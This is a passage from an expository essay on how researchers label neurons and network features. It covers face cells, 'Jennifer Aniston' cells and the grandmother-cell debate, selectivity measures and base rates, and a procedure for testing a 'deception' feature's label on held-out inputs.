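The label researchers give a unit influences which inputs they test it with next. Since naming certain neurons "face cells", for example, they have mostly studied them with faces. In 2023 Vinken and colleagues instead analysed how these cells respond to hundreds of objects that are not faces. The responses were graded, and a cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. This would be unexpected if the cells detected something that only faces have. Vinken and colleagues concluded that face cells respond to general visual features that are abundant in faces.

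*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (Sharma, Vinken and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, found that face cells responded selectively to pictures of everyday objects in which people see a face. But the responses did not correlate with how face-like people rated the pictures, and they did not require the parts to be arranged like a face. The parts that people took for eyes mattered most, although in isolation these were just parts of an object. Testing only real faces and ordinary objects could not have shown whether the cells were responding to faces or to anything resembling an eye.

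Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, complicate this account. They recorded from face cells in monkeys while showing them 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For each cell, they fitted a direction in a 60-dimensional space of image features, pointing from the images that excite the cell least towards those that excite it most. They did this once using the objects and once using the faces. If a cell's responses to all images followed the same rule, the two directions should agree. But the direction fitted to faces explained none of the variation in the responses to objects, and vice versa.

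The two directions did agree between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Then, for faces only, tuning along the two main dimensions of the feature space reversed in 62% of the cells in one region. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to identifying whose face it is. Vinken's group did not analyse changes over time, so the general features they describe may describe only the early response well. Someone labelling a cell therefore has to choose a time window as well as a set of pictures. In a language model, the equivalent choice is which token to read the unit at.

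### Five measures of selectivity

With the inputs chosen, there are several ways to express how selective a unit is. Precision and recall need a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. Let $TP$ be the number of inputs with the concept on which the unit fires, $FP$ the number without the concept on which it fires, and $FN$ the number with the concept on which it stays silent. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

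The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids the choice of threshold. The curve in question plots recall against the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit fires, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it has a simple meaning. Pick one input with the concept and one without it at random, and call the activations $a_C$ and $a_N$:

$$\text{AUC}=P(a_C>a_N)+\tfrac12P(a_C=a_N)$$

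A unit that knows nothing of the concept scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the concept higher scores 1.

A class selectivity index compares the mean activation on inputs with the concept, $\mu_C$, to the mean on all the others, $\mu_N$:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_C-\mu_N}{\mu_C+\mu_N}$$

The index ranges from −1 to 1 when activations are never negative. Neuroscientists use the same formula for pairs of categories. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports average values of 0.63 and 0.64 in the face regions of two monkeys, comparing faces with other images, so the cells fired a little over four times as much to faces. The index is harder to interpret when subtracting a cell's resting rate makes responses negative.

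Treves–Rolls sparseness, named after the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, does not involve a concept at all. For responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to $n$ inputs it is

$$a=\frac{\left(\frac1n\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}$$

A unit that responds equally to $k$ of the $n$ inputs and not at all to the rest scores $k/n$, so a low score means a sparse response. The measure is sensitive to weak responses. A cell that fires ten spikes to one picture out of 100 and none to the others scores 0.01, but if it also fires one spike to each of the others, it scores 0.60. The score also depends heavily on the stimulus set. A cell that fires equally to every face and to nothing else scores 0.1 when ten of the 100 pictures are faces and 0.5 when half of them are.

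### One unit, several verdicts

These measures can disagree about the same unit. Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly and compared several measures that other researchers had used to identify "object detectors". One of these, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and calculates the share that belongs to a single category, ignoring all the unit's weaker activations. Another is the class selectivity index for the category with the highest mean activation.

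Of the 2,239 units examined in one layer, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. An index of 0.9 means that a unit's average activation is 19 times as high for the category that activates it most as for other images. But when a unit is at zero for most images, the average for the others is tiny, so a modest response to one category is enough for a high score. Picking the best of 1,000 categories after seeing the activations also raises the score.

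One unit in another layer looks like a monarch butterfly detector judging by its top 60 images, 59 of which show monarchs, and its selectivity index of 0.92. But the full set of photographs includes 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 give a recall of 5%. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the unit fires on 94% of the monarchs but also on more than 120,000 other photographs, so its precision falls below 1%. Both descriptions are accurate, but reporting only one would be misleading.

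Informedness is meant to balance the two kinds of error. It is recall plus the share of images without the concept that fall below the unit's threshold, minus 1. The butterfly unit scores a high 0.82 out of 1 at its best threshold, yet nearly all the images above that threshold show something other than a monarch.

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Whether one agrees depends on what counts as a detector, which they accept is partly a matter of terminology. The strictest definition requires perfect precision and recall, while a milder one requires only some threshold at which the unit responds to most of the category and most of its responses are correct. The AlexNet units failed to meet even the milder definition, though some evidently respond to features that are more common in one category than in others.

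### When the concept is rare

The butterfly unit does badly partly because only one photograph in 581 shows a monarch. Rarity has an even stronger effect on labels such as "deception". Suppose a unit fires on 90% of passages with the concept and 0.1% of those without it. If a researcher tests it on 1,000 passages of each kind, it fires on 900 with the concept and one without, so its precision is 99.9%.

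Now suppose the concept occurs in one passage out of 10,000. In a million passages, 100 contain the concept and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on about 1,000 of the remaining 999,900. Only 90 of its 1,090 firings are correct, which is a precision of about 8%. The unit has not changed, and neither has its recall. In general, for recall $R$, a firing rate $F$ on inputs without the concept, and a concept that makes up a share $\pi$ of the inputs,

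$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

The AUC does not reveal the problem. If the unit's activation is either on or off, its AUC is 0.95 on both sets of passages, because AUC always compares a passage that contains the concept to one that doesn't. This makes AUC useful for comparing units across datasets with different proportions of the concept, but a poor guide to how often the concept is present when the unit is active.

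A balanced test also estimates $F$ badly. The 0.1% came from one firing on 1,000 passages without the concept. If the unit had fired three times, precision on the balanced set would still be 99.7%, but the estimated precision for the rare concept would drop from 8% to 3%. To reach 90% precision for the rare concept at the same recall, the unit could fire on no more than about one in 100,000 passages without the concept, and a test would need far more than 1,000 such passages to establish that.

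A unit with 8% precision can still be useful. A person who reads the 1,090 passages it flags will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones without reading the rest of the million. But anyone who takes the label literally and concludes from each firing that the passage is deceptive will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

### Whether weak activations count

Most of the butterfly unit's errors come from weak activations, and raising the threshold removes those errors. Whether that is legitimate depends on why the activations are weak. Some may be interference from superposition, like the readings of 0.31 in the pentagon example, which is one reason to ignore them. A threshold above 0.31 would discard those readings.

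Goodfire's work suggests that weak activations also contribute little to the network's predictions. testingthewaters reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model (a transformer that sends each token through only some of its parts) raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. But this figure is an average over the texts used, so it would hardly change if weak activations mattered only on a rare kind of passage, such as one in which the model misleads its user.

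There are also good reasons to count weak activations. Later layers apply their weights to a unit's value whether or not it passes the researcher's threshold, and many small contributions can add up. A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the results can also make almost any unit look precise. If the claim is that a unit responds only to one concept, an input unrelated to the concept that reliably produces a weak activation is a counterexample. For a monitor that raises an alarm above a set level, only activations above that level matter. The fairest practice is to fix the threshold on one set of inputs, measure on another, and report precision and recall at several levels.

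Even the word "weak" needs a reference point. An activation of 0.5 may be exceptional for one neuron and routine for another.

### A declared population of inputs

Wilam's method handles the choice of inputs and the scale of activations together. The concepts are 188 elements of the programming language Python, such as the `for` loop, which repeats a step for each item in a collection. The units are the 147,456 feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code.

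Wilam first lists what can vary around a `for` loop, including variable names, nesting depth, prompt length and nearby statements. The frequency of each variation comes from 253,398 public Python files. A program then draws three sets of prompts at those frequencies and logs every choice, so anyone can see what population the prompts represent.

- *Set A* contains the concept. Here, the word `for` begins a loop.
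- *Set B* contains the same word in another role, for example in a comment, in a piece of quoted text or as part of a name. The surrounding statements are supposed to have the same mix as in set A.
- *Set C* is ordinary code, drawn without regard to any concept.

For every neuron, Wilam reads the activation at the word `for` and subtracts the mean over set B from the mean over set A. Averaging removes the peculiarities of single prompts, and the subtraction removes whatever the neuron does in response to the word alone. To put neurons on a common scale, Wilam converts each activation $x$ before averaging:

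$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at similar positions. Wilam sorts positions into 20 kinds, by the type of token and by which fifth of the prompt it is in. A result of 2 means that the neuron's response to the loop is two standard deviations above its mean response to the word in other roles. The concept's profile is the list of results for all the neurons.

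To measure noise, Wilam draws the prompts twice. Both draws use the same eight basic forms of the loop, with new names and surroundings. The distance between the two profiles is the noise unit,

$$d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Any other difference, such as one between two stages of training, can then be stated as a multiple of $d$. Nine checks follow.

| Check | Question | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
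|---|---|---|
| Twin agreement | Do the two draws give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts does a stable profile need? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change it? | A median of 2.4% of a concept's neurons are sensitive to length, but 49% for `for` |
| Re-weighting | Does a different mix of inputs change it? | It moves by a median of 2.34 noise units |
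| Calibration | Are the stated error ranges wide enough? | Typically yes, but too narrow for 33 of 188 concepts |
| Companions | Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring statements? | Not for any of the eight concepts tested |
| Shuffled labels | Does a profile remain after mixing A with B? | The real profile is a median of 10.7 times the chance level |
| Split halves | Do two halves of one set differ as much as A and B? | The real profile is a median of 12.8 times the chance level |
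| Floor on the spread | Does the minimum allowed value of $\sigma_0$ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks can rule out using the method on a model, while the other seven limit what a researcher may claim. The re-weighting result matters most for choosing inputs. Wilam changed the proportions of the logged factors arithmetically, without rerunning the model, and the profiles of 184 of the 188 concepts changed more than they had between the two draws. So two careful researchers who study the same concept with different mixes of prompts should expect different profiles.

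The shift may look larger than it is because the noise unit is small. Both draws share the same basic forms, and Wilam warns that the unit understates the true noise. A re-weighted profile still pointed in much the same direction as the original, with a median cosine of about 0.91. The choice of measure also matters. With fewer kinds of position, the 5% of neurons that respond most overlapped with the original 5% by only 73% to 87%.

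These top 5%, which Wilam calls a concept's carriers, seem to reflect more than the word on the page. The `for` that begins a loop and the `for` inside a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) share about a quarter of their carriers, compared with 5% expected by chance and 87% for two draws for the same loop. For 14 of the 16 concepts tested at the end of the main training run, switching off the concept's carriers also hurt the model's predictions more than switching off random neurons did. But 5% is 7,373 neurons, and the carriers of one concept tend to carry many others too, so the method doesn't justify labelling any one of them "for loop". Wilam presents the carrier set as a measurement and does not claim that neurons are concepts.

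The same design could test a "deception" feature. Set A would hold passages in which somebody deceives somebody, set B passages with the same vocabulary but no deceit, and set C ordinary text. Sorting the passages would be hard. Python's grammar determines whether a `for` begins a loop, but people disagree about whether a flattering remark or a convenient silence is deceptive, and every disputed passage would make the distinction between sets A and B less clear.

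## Estimating the response to things that were never shown

Measures of selectivity describe how a unit responds to the inputs a researcher has tried, but people apply the unit's label to untested inputs as well. For brain cells, most of the evidence needed to justify this is missing, because a patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in half an hour but may recognise tens of thousands of people, places and things. The long argument over "Jennifer Aniston" cells, the most famous cells in this field, is therefore largely about how they would respond to pictures the patients never saw.

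### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. To find where the seizures began, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobes, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of nearby cells.

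Each patient first had a screening session, usually in the morning, and saw an average of 94 pictures on a laptop. Most showed famous people, landmarks, animals or objects, and the researchers chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face. The researchers then identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond. For a testing session later that day, they collected three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, and added single pictures of other people and things.

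A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded its average before the pictures by more than five standard deviations. The testing sessions yielded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were mixtures of cells that the analysis could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and those responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of them responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object, including eight that did so for two different things.

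The famous cell was in one patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the cell fired about five spikes to each of the seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It hardly fired to the others, and its area under the curve was a perfect 1.00. Other cells also responded to a person's written name. But the Aniston cell did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which is unexpected if it represents Aniston.

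The 80 other pictures also covered fewer than 80 things. A typical testing session had about 89 pictures, many of them different views of the same 14 or so people and objects. Those views help check that a cell responds to a person and not just to one photograph, but ten pictures of the same basketball player do little to show what else the cell might respond to. The screening sessions are better evidence of that because their pictures showed many more things. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, mention that the Aniston cell later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

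Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents one thing, because some of their units responded to two and they had tested only a tiny part of what the patients knew. They also argued that if each cell responded to only one thing out of tens of thousands, researchers who tried a hundred pictures would hardly ever find the right one. They found it fairly often, which suggests that each cell responds to several things.

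### What a hundred pictures can rule out

Suppose a cell responds to a share $p$ of all the things a patient knows, and a researcher shows $n$ of them at random. The chance that the cell ignores all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 pictures the bound is about 3%. If the patient recognises 10,000 things, a cell that didn't respond to 100 of them could still respond to about 300 others. If only one other thing activates the cell, the researchers would need to show 95% of everything the patient knows to have a 95% chance of finding it. The picture that led the researchers to pick the cell doesn't count among the $n$, because they picked the cell for its response to that picture.

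A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how likely each value of $p$ seemed before the experiment. With a uniform prior, under which every value is equally likely, a cell that responds to $k$ of $n$ pictures has an expected response rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, its expected response rate is 2/102, or about 2%, which is about 200 of the 10,000 things. Even a cell that responds to none of the pictures has an expected rate of about 1%.

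The uniform prior heavily influences these results. It treats a rate between 50% and 51% as just as likely as a rate between zero and 1%, and it assigns a probability of only one in 10,000 to rates below one in 10,000. It therefore almost excludes grandmother cells before any data are collected, and a hundred pictures are too few to correct that. A better prior has to be estimated from data on many cells.

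Both calculations also assume that the pictures are a random sample of what the patient knows, but real sets are far from random. If a cell's responses cluster among related things, such as the cast of one television series, a set with one picture from each of a hundred unrelated topics will make the cell seem more selective than it is.

### Pooling the evidence from many cells

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the response rate, $a$, from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. If a patient's memory holds $U$ things, $a$ is $1/U$ for a grandmother cell. They set $a$ to 1/2 for a fully distributed code, in which each cell responds to half of those things.

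They treat each unit as either responding to a picture or not, assume that responses are independent of one another, and assume that every unit has the same $a$. For one unit that responds to $k$ of $S$ pictures, a uniform prior and Bayes' rule give the probability density

$$f(a\mid k)=(S+1)\binom{S}{k}a^k(1-a)^{S-k}$$

The density peaks at $k/S$ and gets narrower as $S$ grows. If one unit responds to none of the pictures, that is weak evidence about $a$, but if 40 units respond to none of the same 88 pictures, $a$ is probably very small. Waydo and colleagues therefore extend the method to whole sessions. For each session they count the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that activated at least one unit. They then calculate the probability of those two counts for each possible $a$, apply Bayes' rule again, and average the resulting curves over the 34 sessions.

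The mean estimate of $a$ was 0.54% when a response had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations, and 1.2% with a threshold of three. Waydo and colleagues conclude that the true value is most likely between 0.2% and 1%. They assume that the region has about a billion cells and that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things. At 0.54%, each thing would then activate about five million cells, and each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 things. A cell labelled "Jennifer Aniston" would also respond to dozens of other things, nearly all of them unknown.

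This estimate is much lower than the 33% they quote for cells in a monkey's temporal lobe. But that figure uses a different measure, Treves–Rolls sparseness, and Magyar and Collins warn that the two measures can give very different impressions of the same cells.

Waydo and colleagues also check their model against the recordings. In a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures, a unit with a response rate of 0.54% has a 38% chance of responding to at least one picture, so about 16 units should respond. On average, only 7.9 did, about half the prediction, while the number of pictures that activated some unit was 16.4, close to the predicted 17.9. They consider the overall agreement very good, but this mismatch would be expected if a few cells responded to many pictures and most responded to almost none, in which case the assumption of a single shared $a$ is wrong.

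### Two populations of cells

Magyar and Collins tested that assumption on later recordings from the same kind of patient, with 97 pictures per session on average. They used the number of units that responded to no pictures, to one, to two and so on. If a share $f_i$ of the cells has response rate $\alpha_i$, the probability that a cell responds to $k$ of $S$ pictures is

$$P(k)=\sum_i f_i\binom{S}{k}\alpha_i^k(1-\alpha_i)^{S-k}$$

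When all 1,194 units in the hippocampus were assumed to share one response rate, the best fit was 0.26% of pictures. When the units were split into two populations, the best fit had 6% of them responding to 2.6% of pictures and the other 94% responding to 0.1%. The table compares the recorded numbers with the numbers implied by the rounded estimates.

| Pictures the unit responded to | Units recorded | Expected with one population | Expected with two |
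|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| Two | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| Three or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

No single rate can produce so many silent units and also so many that respond to three or more pictures. Magyar and Collins tried adding a group of silent units to the model, which improved the fit, but the model still predicted too few units with exactly one response. The units in this second group therefore have to respond occasionally.

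This changes the estimate for a single cell. Of the 113 units that should respond to exactly one picture, about 99 belong to the nearly silent population and 14 to the more active one. Such a unit is expected to respond to about 0.4% of things, or 40 of 10,000, whereas the uniform prior gave 200. If the unit belongs to the nearly silent population, the expected number is 10. The estimate is lower, even with no new data from the cell itself, because the other cells provide a more realistic prior.

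A model with two populations fit well in the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala and poorly in the parahippocampal cortex. Many of the units were also mixtures of cells. When Magyar and Collins assumed that about two thirds of the units contained two cells each, the rate for the nearly silent population in the hippocampus fell to 0.06%. They caution that the two populations need not be different kinds of cell. A cell that rarely responds to famous people might respond to many tunes, so an experiment with music might sort the same cells differently.

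Even a rate of 0.06% does not establish that each cell represents one concept. Magyar and Collins relate the two roughly as follows:

$$\text{response rate}=\frac{\text{concepts active at once}\times\text{concepts per cell}}{\text{concepts stored}}$$

If a person stores a million concepts, counting memories of particular events, the product in the numerator is 600. A cell could then represent a single concept only if each picture activated 600 concepts at once. With 10,000 stored concepts, the product would be six, and a cell for one concept would be much more plausible. The number of stored concepts therefore matters as much as the response rate, and these recordings don't measure that number.

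### Cells and pictures missing from the sample

Cells that respond to more pictures are much easier to find. In a session with 97 pictures, a cell that responds to 2.6% of pictures has a 92% chance of responding at least once. At 0.1% the chance is 9%, and at one in 10,000 it is about 1%. Any cell that does respond will appear to have a rate of at least 1/97, or about 1%, even if its true rate is a hundred times lower. The published examples therefore include too many of the less selective cells and make the very selective ones seem less selective than they are.

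Electrodes also miss many cells. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 to 140 cells within range of a four-wire electrode in one part of the hippocampus, but researchers usually identify between one and five per electrode. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, show how easy it is to miss a cell that fires rarely among its neighbours. One wire picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and only about 1% came from a cell that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal. They could not see the response until they had sorted the spikes by shape.

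If the missing cells belong to the same system, the true average response rate is lower than the estimates. Collins and Jin had already fitted two populations of cells to the 2005 recordings in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*. They allow for perhaps 30 times as many undetected cells as reported ones, and conclude that the nearly silent cells could distinguish 100,000 or more categories, enough for them to be grandmother cells. With 30 completely silent cells for each recorded one, for example, an average rate of 0.1% becomes about one in 30,000.

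This is a large conclusion to base on cells that nobody recorded. Some of them may do something quite different, and a cell's silence during half an hour of pictures is poor evidence that it would respond to one particular person. The estimate also depends on which recorded cells are included. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, it rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

The choice of pictures introduces another bias. Researchers include the patient's relatives, favourite celebrities and hobbies because personally relevant pictures are more likely to produce responses. Cells probably respond to a smaller share of everything the patient knows than of these pictures. Rey and colleagues therefore treat 50 to 150 things per cell as an upper bound, although they accept that cells which responded to one thing might have responded to others if the patient had seen more pictures.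 Testing sessions are even less representative, since researchers choose many of the pictures for having already produced a response.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), Jeffrey Bowers argued that recordings like these are compatible with cells that each code for one familiar thing, even if similar things also activate them weakly. He also suggested that the 50 to 150 items in Waydo's estimate might all be views of the same person.

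Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reject that suggestion. Waydo's $a$ is the share of distinct things that a cell responds to. If each cell responded to only one thing, a rate of 0.2% would mean that the patient knew no more than 500 things, which is far too few. The arithmetic is right, but Waydo and colleagues mention a possibility that partly supports Bowers. The cells might signal which things are recent or familiar, and the system might track only a few hundred of them at a time. A cell could then respond to just one or a few of those, but it would be marking something the patient had come across lately rather than permanently representing a particular thing, such as the patient's grandmother.

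Plaut and McClelland object more broadly that nobody can establish that a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. An experimenter can only estimate how sparse its responses are within the sample. In one monkey study they discuss, one cell out of 850 responded strongly to a single face out of 27. A defender of grandmother cells would say that the other 849 cells code for faces that the experimenters didn't show. But the selective cell might also respond to some of those faces, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

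They also ask what "one thing" means. Bowers presumably ate a particular piece of toast one morning, but he had never seen it before and recognised it only because he knew other pieces of toast. A cell for toast in general would have to ignore differences in bread and toasting that sometimes matter. However the theory defines "one thing", they argue, the cell will respond identically to some things that people can tell apart.

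In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers repeats the reply that the theory concerns only familiar categories. McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip on the dining table only if McClelland can recognise that tulip among others. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and cells at earlier stages of vision can register how this tulip looks. Bowers makes the same point about a 2017 experiment by Chang and Tsao, who found that cells in monkeys respond to single dimensions of a "face space" and took this as evidence against cells for individual faces. The experiment used human faces that the monkeys did not know, and no version of the theory predicts a dedicated cell for an unfamiliar face.

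The reply is fair to the theory, and it shows that missing pictures can weaken the case on both sides, since a set of unfamiliar faces cannot refute a theory about familiar ones and a hundred familiar faces cannot prove it. But the reply provides no positive evidence. Barwich objects that showing grandmother cells are empirically possible is too weak a standard for success. To support the theory, Bowers would need to show that a cell's other strong responses are rare or are always to similar things. The response to Kudrow might pass that test, since Kudrow and Aniston appeared in the same series, but a memory of the series would explain both responses equally well.

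*Measuring sparseness in the brain* (Quian Quiroga and Kreiman, 2010) focuses on how sparse a cell's responses are. This is more useful for judging a label than asking whether the cell responds to only one thing. No feasible experiment could answer that question, but an experiment can estimate the share of familiar things the cell responds to, with a margin of error.

### Other pictures, other estimates

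Later recordings gave very different figures. In *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) used a single viewing session and found that 432 well-isolated cells in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded an average of 26% of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28% of cells encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. Only one of the 1,532 cells recorded behaved like the grandmother cells of earlier studies, according to a university release about the work, *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (Medical Xpress, 2015).

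The researchers suggest that repetition explains the difference. Their patients saw each picture six times, whereas patients in earlier studies saw some pictures up to 50 times and may have formed memories that made the cells more selective. This does not fit the 2005 results well, because the screening sessions in that study also showed each picture six times, and the responsive units already responded to only 3.1% of the pictures. Rey and colleagues found that responses weaken over roughly the first 15 presentations and then level off, but that finding is about how strong a response is, not how many things produce one.

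The definition of a response may explain part of the gap. In Waydo's data, the estimated rate more than doubled when the threshold was lowered from five standard deviations to three. But twice 0.54% is still far below 26%, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the two sets of recordings.

In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) varied how closely the pictures were related. They recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients and showed every patient the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, clothes, fruit and musical instruments. By their criterion, 785 units responded to at least one picture. Of these responsive units, 57% of those in the hippocampus and 43% of those in the amygdala responded to exactly one picture. When a unit responded to several pictures, they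 often belonged to the same category.

The units were less selective overall than in earlier work, and Reber and colleagues think this was probably because the pictures were related. A cell that responds to various wild animals will look like a lion cell if the lion is the only wild animal in the set, but like a cell for wild animals if the set includes nine others. Earlier sets contained people and things chosen to suit each patient's interests. These probably had little in common, so the sets were likely to produce labels that were too narrow.

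Responses too weak to meet the criterion also carried information about a picture's category. One unit preferred clothes, but its response to a denim jacket fell short of the criterion, even though it was the unit's fifth strongest response to any picture. When Reber and colleagues analysed only the units that had not met the criterion for any picture, pictures from the same category still produced more similar patterns of firing across these units than pictures from different categories. There were thousands of these units, and the earlier analyses would have counted them as silent. Reber and colleagues suggest that each cell has a "semantic tuning curve", with its response fading gradually as things become less like the ones it prefers.

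If they are right, a cell that responds to one musical instrument is more likely to respond to another. The statistical models above leave this out because they treat every picture as an independent draw with the same chance of success. The overall rate may still be a good average, but it does not indicate which untested things would activate the cell. To find out, a researcher should test the things closest to those that have already activated it, such as the other actors in *Friends*.

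Researchers have recently also tried to predict how cells respond to new pictures. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (2025) reports on 3,173 cells in the amygdala and hippocampus over four experiments. It proposes that a cell responds to pictures in a particular region of a space of high-level visual features, and the researchers confirmed this pattern with new pictures. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* describes similar regions and argues that they account for sparse responses in the medial temporal lobe, since a small region will contain few of the pictures in any ordinary set.

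A region of this kind is more informative than a response rate because researchers can use it to predict whether the cell will fire for a new picture, then test the prediction. Visual features alone don't easily explain, however, why some cells respond to a written name. The picture sets have also grown. *A human single neuron dataset for object recognition* (2025) includes recordings of 1,204 cells tested with ten images from each of 50 categories. Using 500 pictures instead of 100 lowers the upper bound on a silent cell's response rate from 3% to 0.6%, if one treats the pictures as independent, though 50 categories are still a small part of what a person knows.

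Researchers can also look for signs of a sparse code without identifying what any cell prefers. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* compares the spike counts for new and repeated words across many cells. If a few cells respond very strongly to a few of the repeated words, a small number of very high counts will make the distribution for repeated words more lopsided. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* reports this sign only for items that the patients later remembered and that had increased the cells' firing when first shown. If these cells store memories of particular events, a cell's response to a thing may depend on what happened when the patient saw it, and a label that names only the thing will leave this out.

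Evidence of sparse responses does not rule out a distributed code for categories. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* decoded five categories from 721 cells in 24 patients. Information about each category was spread over many cells, each of which contributed only a small part of the time.

### Reading a network on billions of inputs

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on billions of inputs, instead of stopping after half an hour. If a neuron stays silent on a billion independent samples of web text, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate for such text is three in a billion. Words from the same document are not independent, so the real bound is looser, but the chance of missing a common response is still tiny. Researchers also know how many units the network has and can count those that never fire, as Paulo and colleagues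 did, whereas nobody knows how many silent cells lie around an electrode.

Samples can be small again when somebody has to judge what the inputs contain. A computer can find every passage on which a "deception" feature fires, but a person or another model still has to read the passages to check whether they involve deception. Suppose the reader checks 40 randomly chosen firings and finds deception in all of them. By the same formula as before, up to 7% of the feature's firings could still be on passages without deception. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 passages, and below 0.1% about 3,000. A language model can judge that many, but the bound then depends on its judgements being accurate. If the 40 passages are the ones with the highest activations, the bound doesn't apply, because they are not a random sample of the firings.

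A larger sample of the same text cannot show how the unit responds to inputs of another kind. Suppose a developer has established that a feature fires on fewer than three in a billion honest web passages, and then uses it to monitor a model that writes code and reads error logs. If error logs make up 1% of the new inputs and the feature fires on half of them, it will raise 5,000 false alarms per million inputs, even though the web figure was correct. Testing the feature on a few dozen error logs would have revealed the problem.

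## Testing a label on inputs not used to write it

A label can fit every excerpt used to write it and still fail on new passages. The excerpts that suggested "deception" also fit "secrets" and "dialogue in fiction", so the most useful test inputs are passages that fit some of these labels but not others. Ordinary text contains few such passages, so a researcher has to search for them or write them.

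### The procedure

For the "deception" feature, a full test has seven steps.

1. *Freeze the label.* The researcher fixes the exact wording, and the activation that counts as firing, before looking at any new input.
2. *Write down what the label implies.* This means deciding in advance whether a bluff at poker, a white lie or an honest mistake should activate the feature.
3. *Draw held-out inputs.* These are random passages from documents that supplied none of the original excerpts. Judges who cannot see the activations decide which passages are deceptive.
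4. *Add near misses.* These share words or a topic with deception but contain none. Examples are a well-kept secret, a witness who honestly gets the facts wrong, and an encyclopedia entry on lie detectors.
5. *Generate new positives.* Lies are rare in ordinary text, so somebody has to write more of them, including kinds that the excerpts lacked, such as forged invoices.
6. *Include a domain absent from the first sample.* If the excerpts came from web pages, the test might add emails or the logs of a coding agent.
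7. *Score precision and recall separately*, and do so for each group of inputs. A good average can conceal a feature that fires on every near miss.

Near misses and invented lies are more common in this mixture than in ordinary text, so estimating precision in ordinary use requires the random passages in step 3. Translating the passages into another language tests the separate claim that the unit's response doesn't depend on the language.

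Step 2 is hard because many labels are vague. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that more than 30% of the labels OpenAI's method produced for GPT-2 contain the phrase "related to". One label reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not cover cheese, or Italian food in general. Another names sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. If the researcher decides what a label covers after seeing the activations, almost any result will fit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium than English. That seems hard to do for a concept like "deception", and a written list of borderline cases removes much of the ambiguity with little effort.

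### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

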